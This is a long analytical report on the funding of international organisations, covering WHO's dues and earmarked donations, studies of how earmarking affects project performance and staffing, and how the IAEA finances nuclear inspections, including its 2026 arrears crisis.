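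Dues matter more in the base budget, where they made up 19% of the financing in March 2025. Gifts to the programme as a whole added 9%, and the fees WHO charges on donors' projects to cover administration added 14%. Together, these sources made 42% of the base money flexible. But if donors stopped funding projects, WHO would also lose the flexible money it gets from the fees.

Before leaving WHO, the United States had been its largest donor in every year of the past decade except 2020 and 2021, according to Devex's *Money Matters*. US money was concentrated in a few areas. For example, it supplied 75% of the funding for WHO's work on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*.

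The Gates Foundation, a private charity with no vote in the World Health Assembly, is now WHO's largest single funder. It gave WHO $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, more than half of it for polio and vaccine projects, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*. Germany and the United Kingdom were the next largest funders.

Other donors sometimes fund work that the foundation does not favour. Its critics, quoted in CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, point out that it gives little for strengthening health systems, but other donors do fund this work. A gap remains when no large donor is interested.

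### How flexible the gifts are

Iwunna and colleagues built their dataset from WHO's public records of dues, its audited accounts and its yearly lists of voluntary contributions. They left out money that WHO only passes on to other organisations. They sorted the voluntary contributions into WHO's categories: core, thematic (tied only to a broad subject such as universal health coverage) and specified (tied to something narrower).

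| Type of gift | 2010–2011 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | $235 million (8%) | $285 million (4%) |
| Thematic | $14 million (under 1%) | $480 million (7%) |
| Specified | $2,649 million (91%) | $6,224 million (89%) |

The specified share of voluntary money barely moved, but voluntary money grew from 75% to 88% of the programme budget, so donors' conditions applied to more of WHO's work. Core gifts were also unreliable, falling to $148 million in 2016–2017 before recovering.

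The study counts all funding that was neither core nor thematic as specified, which probably overstates the restrictions a little. For example, it includes WHO's contingency fund for emergencies, even though WHO can decide which outbreaks to spend that money on. WHO also changed its categories during the decade, so the researchers advise caution in comparing years. The pandemic inflated the final figures, since none of the extra money in 2020–2021 went to base programmes.

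Rich countries and donors based in them supplied 90% of voluntary money in 2020, down from 96% in 2010–2011. More surprisingly, upper-middle-income countries gave less in 2020 than lower-middle-income countries. The upper-middle-income group had 27% of world income but gave 3% of member states' voluntary contributions, while the lower-middle-income group had 9% and gave 6%. The study calls this gap consistent, though its rounded figures put the two groups level in 2010–2011, 2012 and 2018.

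The study reports that a small but growing number of governments give thematic money, and that lower-middle-income countries give mostly to outbreak response and the contingency fund. Its main text does not rank donors by how flexible their funding is. The Gates Foundation gave $752 million in specified gifts in 2020–2021, equal to 13% of the approved budget.

The researchers doubt that repeated calls for higher dues will solve the problem. They want WHO's members to find out why donors attach conditions, and note that hardly any published research on this question includes the views of donors or WHO officials.

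### Setting standards and criticising governments

Daugirdas argues in *Funding Global Governance* that donor influence poses the greatest risks to standard-setting and to public criticism of governments. A donor might want a standard that suits one of its industries, and even suspected influence can make other countries trust the standard less. An organisation that criticises a donor may lose that donor's money, so staff may learn to keep quiet.

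Her clearest example comes from the UN. In 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon put the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen on a list of forces that commit grave violations against children. Saudi Arabia threatened to stop funding humanitarian and counterterrorism programmes, and Ban took the coalition off the list. He admitted that he had to consider "the very real prospect" that millions of other children would suffer if countries withdrew their money.

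WHO rarely criticises governments. During the 2003 SARS outbreak its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, who was about to leave office, said that China should have been more open in the early months. The remark was mild, but it stood out because WHO normally deals with governments in private. Members then rewrote the rules on reporting outbreaks and required the Director-General to report on how well the new rules were working. Brundtland's successors could have used those reports to name governments that broke the rules, but they have published the data without country names.

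Daugirdas suggests only that voluntary funding "may help to explain" this caution, and the Chinese case gives reason to look for other causes. Upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China, gave between 1% and 3% of member states' voluntary funding from 2010 to 2020. WHO therefore had little Chinese voluntary funding to lose, but it needed Chinese officials to share information and let its experts in. It would still need that cooperation if all its funding were flexible.

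The UN's human rights office often criticises governments, even though voluntary contributions supplied 63% of its budget in 2019, because criticism is a large part of its job. Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, a former head of the office, decided against seeking a second term partly because he feared that asking governments for their support would make him hold back. Earmarking probably makes criticism riskier, but an organisation's mandate and how it chooses its head may matter more.

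The evidence that donors underfund WHO's standard-setting is stronger than the evidence that they distort it. In March 2025 the budget heading for standards, which also covers health data, was 76% funded, compared with 86% for the base budget on the same measure. WHO gave this heading a relatively large share of flexible funds, partly because donors were less interested in it.

Since 2016 WHO has refused money from companies for setting standards. It has no equivalent rule for governments, though officials try not to depend on a single government for such work. WHO's lawyers also screen agreements for unacceptable conditions, such as requiring WHO to hire the donor's own citizens or to keep the money from countries the donor has sanctioned. Outsiders cannot check how well this screening works, because WHO publishes who gave and how much, but not what each earmark requires. Daugirdas therefore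 wants disclosure first and formal rules afterwards. She also warns that staff who need the money are in a weak position to refuse it.

Money given without an earmark can still raise suspicions that the donor is influencing WHO's work. In May 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, pledged $57 million towards WHO's base budget, according to eNCA. In the same two-year budget period, WHO issued guidance on the class of obesity drugs that made the company famous. A standard-setting body has to explain a coincidence like this, even though it is not evidence of influence.

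### The case for earmarks

The best argument for earmarks is that WHO might receive less money without them. Specified gifts to WHO more than doubled in the decade to 2020–2021, while members kept dues almost flat. If a government would otherwise have given nothing, its vaccine grant supports vaccination without taking money from emergency preparedness. But if it would have given the same sum without conditions, the earmark prevents WHO from spending that money on preparedness or other priorities.

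Around 2004, WHO gave donors an alternative to earmarking by setting up an account for core gifts, which the Director-General could use wherever money was short. By 2016–2017, these gifts were only 4% of voluntary contributions. Most donors evidently preferred to keep their conditions, although we can't infer from this how many would have stopped giving without them. The supply of earmarked money may also have made it easier for governments to leave dues frozen for so long.

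Donors also want concrete results to show their voters, such as the number of children vaccinated through a polio grant. Some think they can pick more effective projects than the Assembly can. The senior US senator Mitch McConnell, who had polio as a child, supported WHO's eradication work for years and probably would not have felt the same about its administration.

This kind of accountability is to the donor's taxpayers, however, not to the other members. Margaret Chan, Director-General before Tedros, welcomed the growth in gifts as a sign of confidence but complained that it "lets resources drive priorities". Gigafact's *Is the Gates Foundation the largest non-government funder* (2020) records that in 2014 she called her budget "driven by what I call donor interests".

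### What WHO has tried

In 2013 Chan persuaded the Assembly to approve the whole budget instead of only the part that dues paid for. The Assembly began to cap the voluntary money WHO could collect, overall and for each of six categories of work, and gave her more freedom to move dues to neglected programmes. Donors could still leave unpopular categories short of money, because the caps limited what they could give but didn't require them to give anything.

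WHO then tried to loosen the earmarks by asking donors to name a broad theme or region instead of a project. This probably explains much of the growth in thematic gifts. Core gifts also grew, from $238 million in March 2023 to $398 million two years later, which was still less than a tenth of the base budget.

In May 2024 WHO launched an investment round, which asks donors to pledge money for 2025–2028 in advance, preferably without conditions, so that WHO can plan. A pledging event a year later raised at least $170 million, according to DevelopmentAid, while eNCA put the total at $210 million. Spread over the four years, the lower figure is about 2% of the annual base budget. Eight of the donors included some flexible money.

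The round has added many new donors but has done less to replace the large ones. Mongolia and Cambodia were among 44 first-time contributors, many of them poorer countries, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*. But 25 African members had not pledged when WHO Africa reviewed the results, and it warned that pledges were "far from actual disbursements".

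Raising dues is the most ambitious remedy. In 2022 members agreed to increase them in stages from $957 million to $2,182 million per two-year budget. The higher amount was half of the base budget for 2022–2023, whereas an independent panel on the pandemic had recommended two-thirds. In a speech published by WHO (2026), Tedros put the starting point at 14% of the base budget, but $957 million was 22% of it. His figure probably refers to the whole budget.

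The Assembly approved 20% rises in members' dues in 2023 and again in 2025, bringing the total billed to about $1.38 billion. Three more rises of about 17% each would reach the target. Tedros said in February 2026 that without the 2025 rise WHO would have been "in a far worse situation than we are".

Iwunna and colleagues gave the target date as 2028–2029, but WHO now gives 2030–2031. Tedros expects the final three votes in 2027, 2029 and 2031. Each earlier rise took effect the January after its vote, so the last would take effect only in 2032.

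The American exit also makes the target worth less. Other members' dues should cover about a quarter of the 2026–2027 base budget. Dues covered about 18% of the previous base budget, but roughly half of the increase is due to WHO cutting its budget. If members approve every remaining rise and nobody takes over the American share, dues will reach about $1.7 billion, or 40% of a budget the size of today's.

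That would still be a large change, because WHO could then pay for its administration and have much more left for work that donors ignore. But it depends on governments agreeing three more times to pay more while they are cutting their aid budgets. The first vote is due in May 2027, at the Assembly that will also choose Tedros's successor (WHO, 2026).

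## What studies find about earmarking, staff and performance

WHO's history can't show whether its programmes would have done better with flexible money, because there is no otherwise identical organisation with flexible funding to compare it with. Researchers have tried to address this by comparing thousands of projects, some earmarked and some not, and organisations that depend on earmarks to different degrees. Nearly all of this work is about development aid, where evaluators routinely grade projects.

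### Two predictions about donor control

Governments give work to an international organisation partly because its staff know things that their own officials don't. The World Bank has financed primary schools in the Democratic Republic of Congo and filters for Chinese coal plants, and few aid ministries could supervise both. But this expertise also makes the staff hard to control. They write the memos and proposals that governments rely on, and they can choose what to emphasise.

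Principal-agent theory treats the secretariat as the states' agent and predicts that tighter control improves results. Unmonitored staff may do too little or pursue their own aims, which the theory calls slack. A donor that earmarks its money and asks for regular reports leaves less room for slack, so earmarked projects should do better.

Other researchers predict that a donor who insists on control loses the expertise it was paying for. Staff cannot adapt a plan when conditions change, and they lose time to fundraising and paperwork. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2023), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, note that WHO wrote 3,000 reports to individual donors in 2016, or about twelve every working day. Heinzel and Reinsberg (2024), in *Trust funds and the sub-national effectiveness of development aid*, repeat Baumann and Weinlich's point that WHO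 responded badly to Ebola in 2014 because it could not use earmarked money for the response.

Donor control mostly adds paperwork when the staff already want what the donors want, though some of that paperwork may be worthwhile when their goals differ.

### Projects at five development lenders

The largest comparison found that earmarked projects did slightly worse than others. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) covers 7,571 projects in more than 150 countries, approved between 1990 and 2020 by the World Bank, three regional development banks and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). It counts a project as earmarked if any of its money came from earmarked contributions, which the World Bank holds in separate accounts called trust funds.

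The researchers measured performance by the grades that the lenders' own evaluators gave. At the World Bank, these run from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 6 (very satisfactory). They used the grade for how well the Bank's team did its job, which is separate from the grade for whether the project met its goals. They converted the other lenders' grades to the same scale and allowed for differences between countries, sectors and years, since earmarked money seems to go more often to fields such as health and education.

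| Lender | Projects | Difference in grade for earmarked projects |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 6,246 | −0.07 |
| Asian Development Bank | 832 | −0.03 |
| IFAD | 251 | +0.20 |
| African Development Bank | 179 | −0.39 |
| Caribbean Development Bank | 14 | −0.18 |

At the World Bank, the difference is equivalent to seven in every hundred earmarked projects dropping one grade, with the rest unchanged. Only the World Bank and African results are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. More than four-fifths of the projects came from the World Bank, so the overall result mostly reflects that organisation.

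Earmarking had a clearer effect on costs. Across about 3,000 projects, the World Bank spent about 53% more per year supervising earmarked projects than comparable core-funded ones.

Heinzel and colleagues blame the extra administrative work. In investment projects, the Bank seems to have compensated by spending more staff time, which raised costs but limited the damage to grades. Loans that support a government's general budget are shorter and leave more to the borrower, so the Bank could do less of this. Supervision costs stayed lower for these loans, and grades appeared to fall further. This fits the explanation, but neither fall in grades was statistically significant when the researchers analysed the two kinds of loan separately.

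### When donors choose the projects

A donor may earmark money for a pet project that would have gone badly whoever paid for it. The project's lower grade would then mostly reflect the donor's choice rather than reporting rules. Selection could also hide some of the harm from earmarking, because donors that care more about performance tend to be more interested in earmarking and may pick better projects.

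To deal with this, the researchers used differences between the World Bank's seventeen types of loan, some of which donors like much more than others. About 80% of traditional investment loans involved trust funds, compared with about 35% of loans for policy reform. The researchers used each project's loan type and year to predict how likely it was to have earmarked money, and then tested whether projects with a higher predicted chance got lower grades. A donor's preference for a particular project has little effect on that prediction.

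With this method, known as an instrumental variable, the estimated loss is nearly half a grade, six or seven times the simple estimate. The method is reliable only if the type of loan affects grades only through earmarking, after allowing for how well the Bank performed on similar loans. The researchers' own check showed that the result could fail if some other influence accounted for 15% of the estimated effect on grades, or 6% of the effect on costs. They consider this margin acceptable, but it is thin. The method also implies that earmarking makes supervision about twenty times as expensive, which is hard to believe. The simple comparison is probably closer to the truth, even though it cannot rule out pet projects as an explanation.

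The result also depends on the grade used. It holds for project design and supervision, but not for whether projects met their goals. When the researchers sorted projects into successes and failures, earmarking made a significant difference only if they did not count "moderately satisfactory" projects as successes. The study is therefore good evidence that earmarked projects are harder to run, but weaker evidence that they achieve less.

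### Results on the ground

Heinzel and Reinsberg measured local economic activity instead of using project grades. They divided the developing world into squares 50 kilometres across and studied 681 World Bank projects aimed at short-term growth. In their main comparison, economic activity rose by about 10% in squares with a core-funded project and about 5% in squares with an earmarked one. Across all their methods, the estimates ranged from 3% to 10.3% for core-funded projects and from 1.6% to 5.5% for earmarked ones.

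A 10% rise in an area's total output is large for an aid project, and some of it probably had other causes. Squares with projects were already developing differently from the others before the money arrived. The researchers reweighted their data to correct for this, and core-funded projects still did better. But their data showed only whether a project had any trust-fund money, so a project with a small earmarked top-up counted the same as one that donors had paid for almost entirely.

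Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria (2024), in *Core funding and the performance of international organizations*, examined up to 3,590 UN Development Programme projects in 128 countries. Projects with more core money had less funding in total, but they achieved more of their objectives, and human development was higher in the regions where they took place. For donors, this is a less one-sided case against earmarks than the World Bank studies make, because a large project that meets fewer of its objectives may still help more people than a small one that meets nearly all of them.

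### Whole organisations

Earmarks might also harm an organisation in ways that aren't visible in any single project, for example by taking up the time of its planners and accountants. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya looked for such harm in 64 assessments of 32 organisations between 2009 and 2021. The assessments came from the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), through which 22 governments jointly review international organisations.

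The researchers combined MOPAN's many indicators into a process score and an outcome score. The process score covers whether an organisation has sound routines for planning, managing, working with partners and learning from its results. The outcome score covers whether its work achieves useful and lasting results. Both scores are relative to other organisations that MOPAN assessed by similar methods, so zero is the average.

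Organisations with an earmarked share 30 percentage points higher had process scores about 0.4 lower, which is more than a third of the typical spread between organisations. The World Food Programme, for example, got 92% of its money with earmarks. If the relationship is causal, cutting that share to 62% would raise its process score from −0.58 to −0.19, still slightly below average. The researchers found no significant relationship between earmarking and outcomes.

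In these data, organisations with better processes did not tend to have better outcomes. The International Organization for Migration was among the worst on process and among the best on outcomes, while the Asian Development Bank was the reverse. Earmarking also does not fully determine an organisation's process score. UNICEF scored better than its heavy earmarking would predict, and the score of the UN's humanitarian coordination office improved by more than one standard deviation between 2015 and 2020–21, after an internal review led to a reorganisation.

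Donors may also earmark because an organisation is badly run. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya find this less plausible, since reforms need flexible money and a disappointed donor can leave. But a donor that distrusts the management and still wants the work done has an obvious reason to attach conditions. The researchers tried to separate cause from effect by using competition between organisations with similar mandates, which gives donors more power to insist on earmarks. The estimate was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant once they included all their controls, which is not surprising with only 46 usable observations.

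With so few assessments, the study could also have missed a real effect on outcomes. Even so, its policy advice goes beyond its results in telling donors that earmarked money supports "less relevant and less sustainable" activities. Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* similarly argues that earmarked funding is good at generating activity but does poorly on quality and outcomes. The evidence is stronger for the claim about quality than for the one about outcomes, on which the studies disagree.

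### Staff numbers and contracts

Voluntary money lets an organisation hire more people, but on less secure terms. Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, followed the funding and staffing of 15 UN agencies over time. Staff numbers rose after voluntary contributions increased. But agencies that came to depend on voluntary money for a larger share of their income later reduced the share of their staff with permanent contracts.

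The two findings are compatible. Suppose an agency has 100 staff, 70 of them permanent, and a new grant pays for 50 more on short contracts. Nobody has lost a job, but the agency now has 150 staff and the permanent share has fallen from 70% to 47%. Ege and Bauer read the shift as a sensible reaction to uncertain income, because an agency that cannot count on next year's money avoids offering permanent contracts.

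They also see a danger to the autonomy and professionalism of the staff. An official with a permanent post can give unwelcome advice and still expect a salary next year. This danger is a reasonable inference, since the study measures contracts and does not observe whether short-term staff behave differently. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya quote a MOPAN review of UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, which attributed its heavy use of short-term appointments to earmarked funds and warned of risks to "staff continuity and capacity".

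Staff don't necessarily oppose earmarks. In *Understanding Resourcing Trade-offs in International Organizations*, Heinzel, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2026) gave staff of six UN organisations randomly varied descriptions of earmarked funding. Staff preferred earmarks that supported their own area of work, but the type of earmark did not affect how much funding they thought their organisation should have. A vaccine specialist may welcome a vaccine grant even if flexible money would be better for the organisation as a whole, so a secretariat that wants to refuse restrictive gifts may face opposition from its own staff.

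### Influence through appointments

In *Earmarking, Staffing and Control of International Organizations*, Thorvaldsdottir compared how strictly governments earmark their funding with how many of their citizens work for UN agencies. Governments with more nationals on the staff attached looser conditions to their money. She argues that these governments need earmarks less because they can also influence an agency through its staff.

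The pattern also held for staff in non-policy jobs, which Thorvaldsdottir found surprising. This result fits her explanation less well, since these staff presumably have little influence over what the organisation does. Another possible explanation is that some governments are more committed to the UN, and so both give flexible money and encourage their citizens to work there.

Zaccaria and Reinsberg (2025), in *Informal state influence in international organizations*, ask whether donors use earmarks differently when one of their own nationals heads the organisation. A government may earmark less because it trusts the head, or more because it finds it easier to arrange the projects it wants.

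Governments can also use money to influence appointments. In interviews for *Behind closed doors* (2024), UN officials described how governments use financial contributions, social networks and the grooming of candidates to shape who gets UN jobs. Lundgren and Strindevall (2023) reviewed 76 publications on influence in aid organisations and concluded that influence comes from continuous work through several channels. A ban on earmarks would close one of these channels and give donors more reason to use the others.

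### Who graded the work, and who studied it

The World Bank's evaluators work for the Bank, and MOPAN belongs to governments that fund the organisations it assesses. A government with a low opinion of an organisation could both earmark its money and score it poorly in a MOPAN survey, which would link earmarks to poor scores even if earmarks did no harm. At the World Bank, an evaluator may first decide whether a project succeeded and then grade the staff to match. Heinzel and colleagues' result held when they controlled for each project's outcome grade. They also compared the grades with a count of the targets each project had met, and found no sign that evaluators treated earmarked projects differently.

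One group of researchers wrote most of these studies. Bernhard Reinsberg wrote or co-wrote all those that compare projects, and he leads a research programme on earmarking with £1.4 million of British public funding, according to the University of Glasgow's *Resourcing International Organisations*. Because the studies share authors and methods, their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between rival groups would be. This is no reason to distrust the results, and the team has published data that others can check.

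The studies also cover a period, ending in 2021 at the latest, when earmarked money was growing and core money was fairly stable. According to the OECD, contributions to multilateral development organisations peaked at $107.6 billion in 2023 and fell by 15% in 2024, with sharp drops in both core and earmarked money. An organisation losing funding in this way may have to choose between an earmarked grant and no grant. Trust funds spread at the World Bank partly for this reason. When the United States withheld money in the 1990s to press for reforms, other donors set up a trust fund to cover the gap.

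### From aid projects to inspections

These studies would not detect some of the ways an inspector can fail. An evaluator can tell that a badly run school project wasted money by counting the classrooms afterwards. But an inspectorate that is lenient towards a donor may still finish its reports on time and within budget, and it could score well on most of MOPAN's process indicators. The average loss of 0.07 of a grade at the World Bank is therefore almost no help in estimating how often an inspector would overlook a violation.

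The findings on costs and contracts probably apply better to an inspectorate, because they do not depend on anything specific to aid. An inspectorate funded by short grants would also have to report to each donor and would struggle to offer long careers. Losing permanent posts could do more damage to an inspectorate than to an aid agency, because the government paying for an inspector's short contract may also be under inspection.

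None of these studies measures whether donors get lenient treatment. Reinsberg and Taggart come closest in *How Does Earmarked Foreign Aid Affect Recipient‐Country Ownership?* (2025), where they argue that earmarks can make organisations more accountable to donors, to the detriment of the countries that receive the aid. Daugirdas's warning about organisations that judge their own members is still based on individual cases, such as the Saudi threat to the UN in 2016.

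Flexible money may not stop a secretariat from favouring large funders. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, built a mathematical model of an organisation that recommends projects to its member states. In the model, the secretariat slants its recommendations towards the most powerful state, even though it does not share that state's interests. Because the model is about shares of votes and costs, it suggests that a large payer of ordinary dues could also get favourable advice.

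The case for some outside control is stronger for a compute custodian than for an aid agency, because careless reviewers could approve a dangerous project and overcautious ones could block a safe one. But donors are badly placed to exercise that control if they or their companies are also applicants. An applicant wants approval whether or not the review was any good, while an aid donor usually wants the project to succeed, even if it has other motives. The IAEA is a closer comparison than any development bank, because it uses both dues and gifts to inspect some of the states that pay for it.

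## How the IAEA pays for nuclear inspections

The IAEA pays its inspectors' salaries entirely from members' dues, but it expects more than two-fifths of its money each year to come from outside its regular budget. Director General Rafael Grossi's 2023 proposal to members totaled €749 million a year for 2024 and 2025, according to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*. The regular budget was €427.7 million of that, or 57%, and almost all the rest was voluntary money that the agency hoped to receive.

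Safeguards, the agency's term for its inspections and the analysis that supports them, took 39% of the regular budget, or about €167 million a year. Management took 22%, and the rest went to nuclear power, safety and security, medicine and farming, and help for developing countries.

Members have since become stricter. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a statement to the agency's 35-member Board, refers to a "zero nominal growth budget", which stays the same in euros, with nothing added for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, a frozen budget buys almost 6% less after two years.

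### The rule on inspectors' pay

The IAEA must pay for inspections and inspectors' salaries from its regular budget. It may use voluntary contributions for research, equipment, computer systems, training and temporary staff who are not inspectors. IAEA officials explained this rule in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress. They said the agency cannot rely on voluntary contributions for its core work because nobody is obliged to make them.

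Their reason is reliability, but the rule also protects the agency's independence. No government can pay for extra inspections of a rival, or end inspections of a friend by cancelling a grant. The agency bases how often it inspects a country on that country's safeguards agreement, nuclear material and types of facilities.

The table shows the effect in 2022, using GAO figures that exclude in-kind contributions and the agency's separate fund for developing countries.

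| Use of the money | Regular budget | Voluntary cash | Voluntary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | $160.6 million | $27.4 million | 15% |
| All other programmes | $257.3 million | $91.1 million | 26% |

Without such a rule, work can end up depending on donors. This happened with nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material from thieves and terrorists. When the agency expanded this work in 2002, members considered two options that would make everyone pay and two that would leave it to donors. They chose a voluntary fund without even a target for each country. Some members have wanted to pay for the work from assessed dues ever since, but the membership has never reached a consensus to do so.

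The rule has some gaps. In 2022 governments paid for 35 "cost-free experts" in the safeguards department, who can stay for up to seven years, and for 24 junior officers. Some of them worked on data evaluation and on analysing how countries produce and use nuclear fuel. So a donor who cannot pay the inspector who takes a sample can still pay someone who helps interpret the results. GAO also lists $750,000 from the United States for the agency's safeguards expenses at American sites and $2 million for its safeguards work in Ukraine, but does not explain how these payments fit with the rule.

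### Why the regular budget hardly grows

Because the agency can pay inspectors only from dues, its regular budget limits how many it can employ. Since the 1980s, members have mostly held that budget to zero real growth, meaning it rises only with inflation. They have made a few exceptions, such as a 10% real increase over several years, which they approved in 2003.

GAO traces the policy to a 1985 UN decision. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, attribute it to the Geneva Group, an alliance of the large Western contributors. Since the 1960s, when UN organisations were quickly gaining members, the group has consulted on how to restrain their costs. In the 1980s it began to press for zero real growth throughout the UN system, whatever an agency's work, and it later moved to zero nominal growth. The two accounts are compatible because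 the UN's members decide its budget. The Kassebaum dispute showed that the large contributors were then pushing hard for restraint in New York too.

Besides the Geneva Group, disagreement over how to divide the budget is probably another obstacle. Mayhew and Kirsten report that the hardest part of the budget talks is usually balancing "promotional" work, such as help with nuclear medicine, against work such as safeguards. Many developing countries joined the agency for the promotional work, so a government that wants to pay for more inspectors may have to pay for more promotional work too.

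Even zero real growth is hard to get when prices rise quickly. The 2023 budget originally allowed for inflation of 1.7%. By October 2022 the agency had lost 11% of its purchasing power in fifteen months, and the electricity bill at its safeguards laboratory outside Vienna had more than doubled. Grossi asked for another 9.9%, and in January 2023 a special session of the General Conference, in which all members sit, approved 4.9%.

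The IAEA's regular budget rose from €390.2 million to €415.9 million, but the agency estimated that it needed about €435 million to keep up with rising prices. Safeguards received €163.8 million, roughly €8 million less than they needed to keep up.

The agency has tried to get more out of each inspector. It makes more use of cameras and sensors that send data to its offices, and it increasingly plans inspections around the ways a particular country might build a weapon rather than facility by facility. Planning this way is probably a better use of scarce inspectors, but it also gives staff more discretion over where to look, which makes it easier for countries to suspect bias.

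Holding down the regular budget has not made governments give less overall. Voluntary money grew from about a third of the agency's resources in 2018 to about two-fifths in 2023. Carlson and Tilemann describe governments that insisted on a small regular budget and then paid separately for the programmes they thought vital. The United States gave the agency $89.8 million in voluntary cash in 2022, nearly as much as the $105 million it paid towards the regular budget. Because donors can earmark voluntary money, keeping the regular budget small gives them more control.

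### How shielding divides the cost of safeguards

The IAEA divides its regular budget much as the UN does, by capacity to pay, but for decades it gave poorer countries a discount on safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The cost of safeguards was bound to rise, and most countries that had to sign agreements were developing ones. In 1971 the IAEA's members agreed to charge developing countries less for safeguards, an arrangement later known as shielding, and to charge the other members more.

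Suppose safeguards cost 100 and the poorer countries would normally owe 10. If shielding halves their share, they pay 5, and everyone else's share rises from 90 to 95.

The agency began to phase out the discount in 2006. Countries in the highest of four income groups lost it over seven years, the next over twelve and the third over seventeen. The least developed countries have twenty-five years, until about 2031. The discount may partly explain why the United States paid 25% of the regular budget in 2022, when its rate at the UN was 22%. Another reason is that the agency has fewer members than the UN to share the bill.

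The discount made the growth of inspections in the 1970s easier for poor countries to accept. As the discount disappears, they pay a larger share of any increase in the safeguards budget, which gives them another reason to prefer zero growth.

### National support programmes

Member states have long believed that the IAEA should carry out inspections and leave research to them, so it depends on governments for much of its technology. The United States set up the first national support programme for safeguards in 1977, and by January 2024 there were 23, plus one run by the European Commission. These programmes give cash, usually earmarked, or help in kind, such as laboratory work and courses for inspectors.

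This earmarking is milder than most of what WHO receives, because the agency proposes the work. Every two years it publishes a list of what its safeguards work needs. It turns these needs into specific requests, called tasks, and sends them to the governments it thinks most likely to help, taking each country's interests into account. Each government chooses which tasks to accept. This makes it hard for a donor to invent a project, though it can still leave a need unmet.

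Of the 410 tasks under way in 2022, the United States was responsible for 105, about a quarter. The European Commission had 35, France 29, the United Kingdom 28, Russia 12 and China 3. China's share of the technical help is much smaller than its share of the dues.

American support for safeguards came to $30.7 million that year, with 43% of it in kind.

| US support for safeguards, 2022 | Cash ($ million) | In kind ($ million) |
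|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance requested by the agency | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| Urgent projects | 1.35 | 4.0 |
| Analysis of environmental samples | 0 | 4.5 |
| Safeguards at US government sites | 0.75 | 0 |
| Safeguards in Ukraine | 2.0 | 0 |

The American cash alone was 64% of all the voluntary cash the safeguards programme received. Many governments do not put a value on their help in kind, so nobody can calculate the American share of the total.

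The US Department of Energy spent another $103.4 million on work that might help safeguards, such as research in its own laboratories and training for other countries. None of this money went to the agency, but it equaled almost two-thirds of the agency's regular safeguards budget.

The agency does no research of its own, so it has to wait for others to take an interest in the equipment it needs, and getting that equipment can take many years. In 2007 it proposed a system to check cylinders of uranium without an inspector present. Two American laboratories developed ways of analysing the measurements, and in 2013 the agency formally asked the United States for a prototype, which arrived in February 2022.

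The agency wants to depend less on a few large donors. Switzerland, Norway and the United Arab Emirates have started support programmes since 2021, the first new ones since 2013. The agency has also signed agreements with seven organisations, including research institutes and the training academy of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. GAO did not establish whether any of these organisations gives money.

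### Paying to monitor the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tested the dividing rule because it gave the agency a large new inspection job in the middle of a budget cycle. Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment and accept much closer monitoring. The IAEA told its Board that the extra work would cost about €9.2 million a year, or 7% of its regular safeguards budget for 2016.

That budget had no money for the deal, so in 2016 the agency relied on voluntary contributions to cover the additional cost. It then began paying for part of the work from dues. By 2018 it was reporting to the Board that it needed €4.0 million a year in extrabudgetary money, which left €5.2 million, or 57% of the total, for the regular budget to cover.

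The voluntary contributions let monitoring begin on time, and the deal would have had little value if nobody could check compliance. But for that first year, a sensitive inspection job depended on these contributions, many of which came from governments with a strong interest in the result. A reserve for new inspection tasks, funded in advance by all members, would have avoided this.

### Late dues in 2026

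Keeping inspections in the regular budget does not help if members do not pay their dues. The United States and China together owe 45% of the agency's budget, about $250 million a year. Carlson and Tilemann report that both have increasingly paid late. Under the formula used earlier for the UN, an organisation that loses 45% of its dues uses up its reserves about twice as fast as one that loses 22%.

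The agency had already nearly run out of cash in September 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Members owed it more than €200 million, and 44% of them, "including the major donors", were behind on their payments. Grossi told the Board that within a month he would be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on. He knew of only one similar episode, in 1995.

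He also thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency "use some money in a creative way" to get through the month. He did not say what the money was, but it was presumably a voluntary contribution whose conditions the United States had agreed to relax. If so, one of the governments that caused the shortage could also relieve it as a favour.

At the end of 2021, members owed the regular budget €81.2 million. By the end of 2025 they owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's dues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). The EU called the increase "unprecedented" but was reassured that the agency's overall finances were stable.

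On 8 June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not paid that year's dues, including some of the largest contributors. The agency was still operating when its General Conference opened on 14 September, so it must have collected some money or put off some bills. That month, Carlson and Tilemann wrote that the crisis was continuing.

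They also think the threat of losing a vote has so far deterred long defaults at the IAEA but, as at the UN, doesn't deter a large payer from paying nine months late. Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time, and their money in effect keeps the agency running while it waits for the two largest payers.

The situation is worse at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. According to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026), the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid. Its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. The organisation may have to interrupt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

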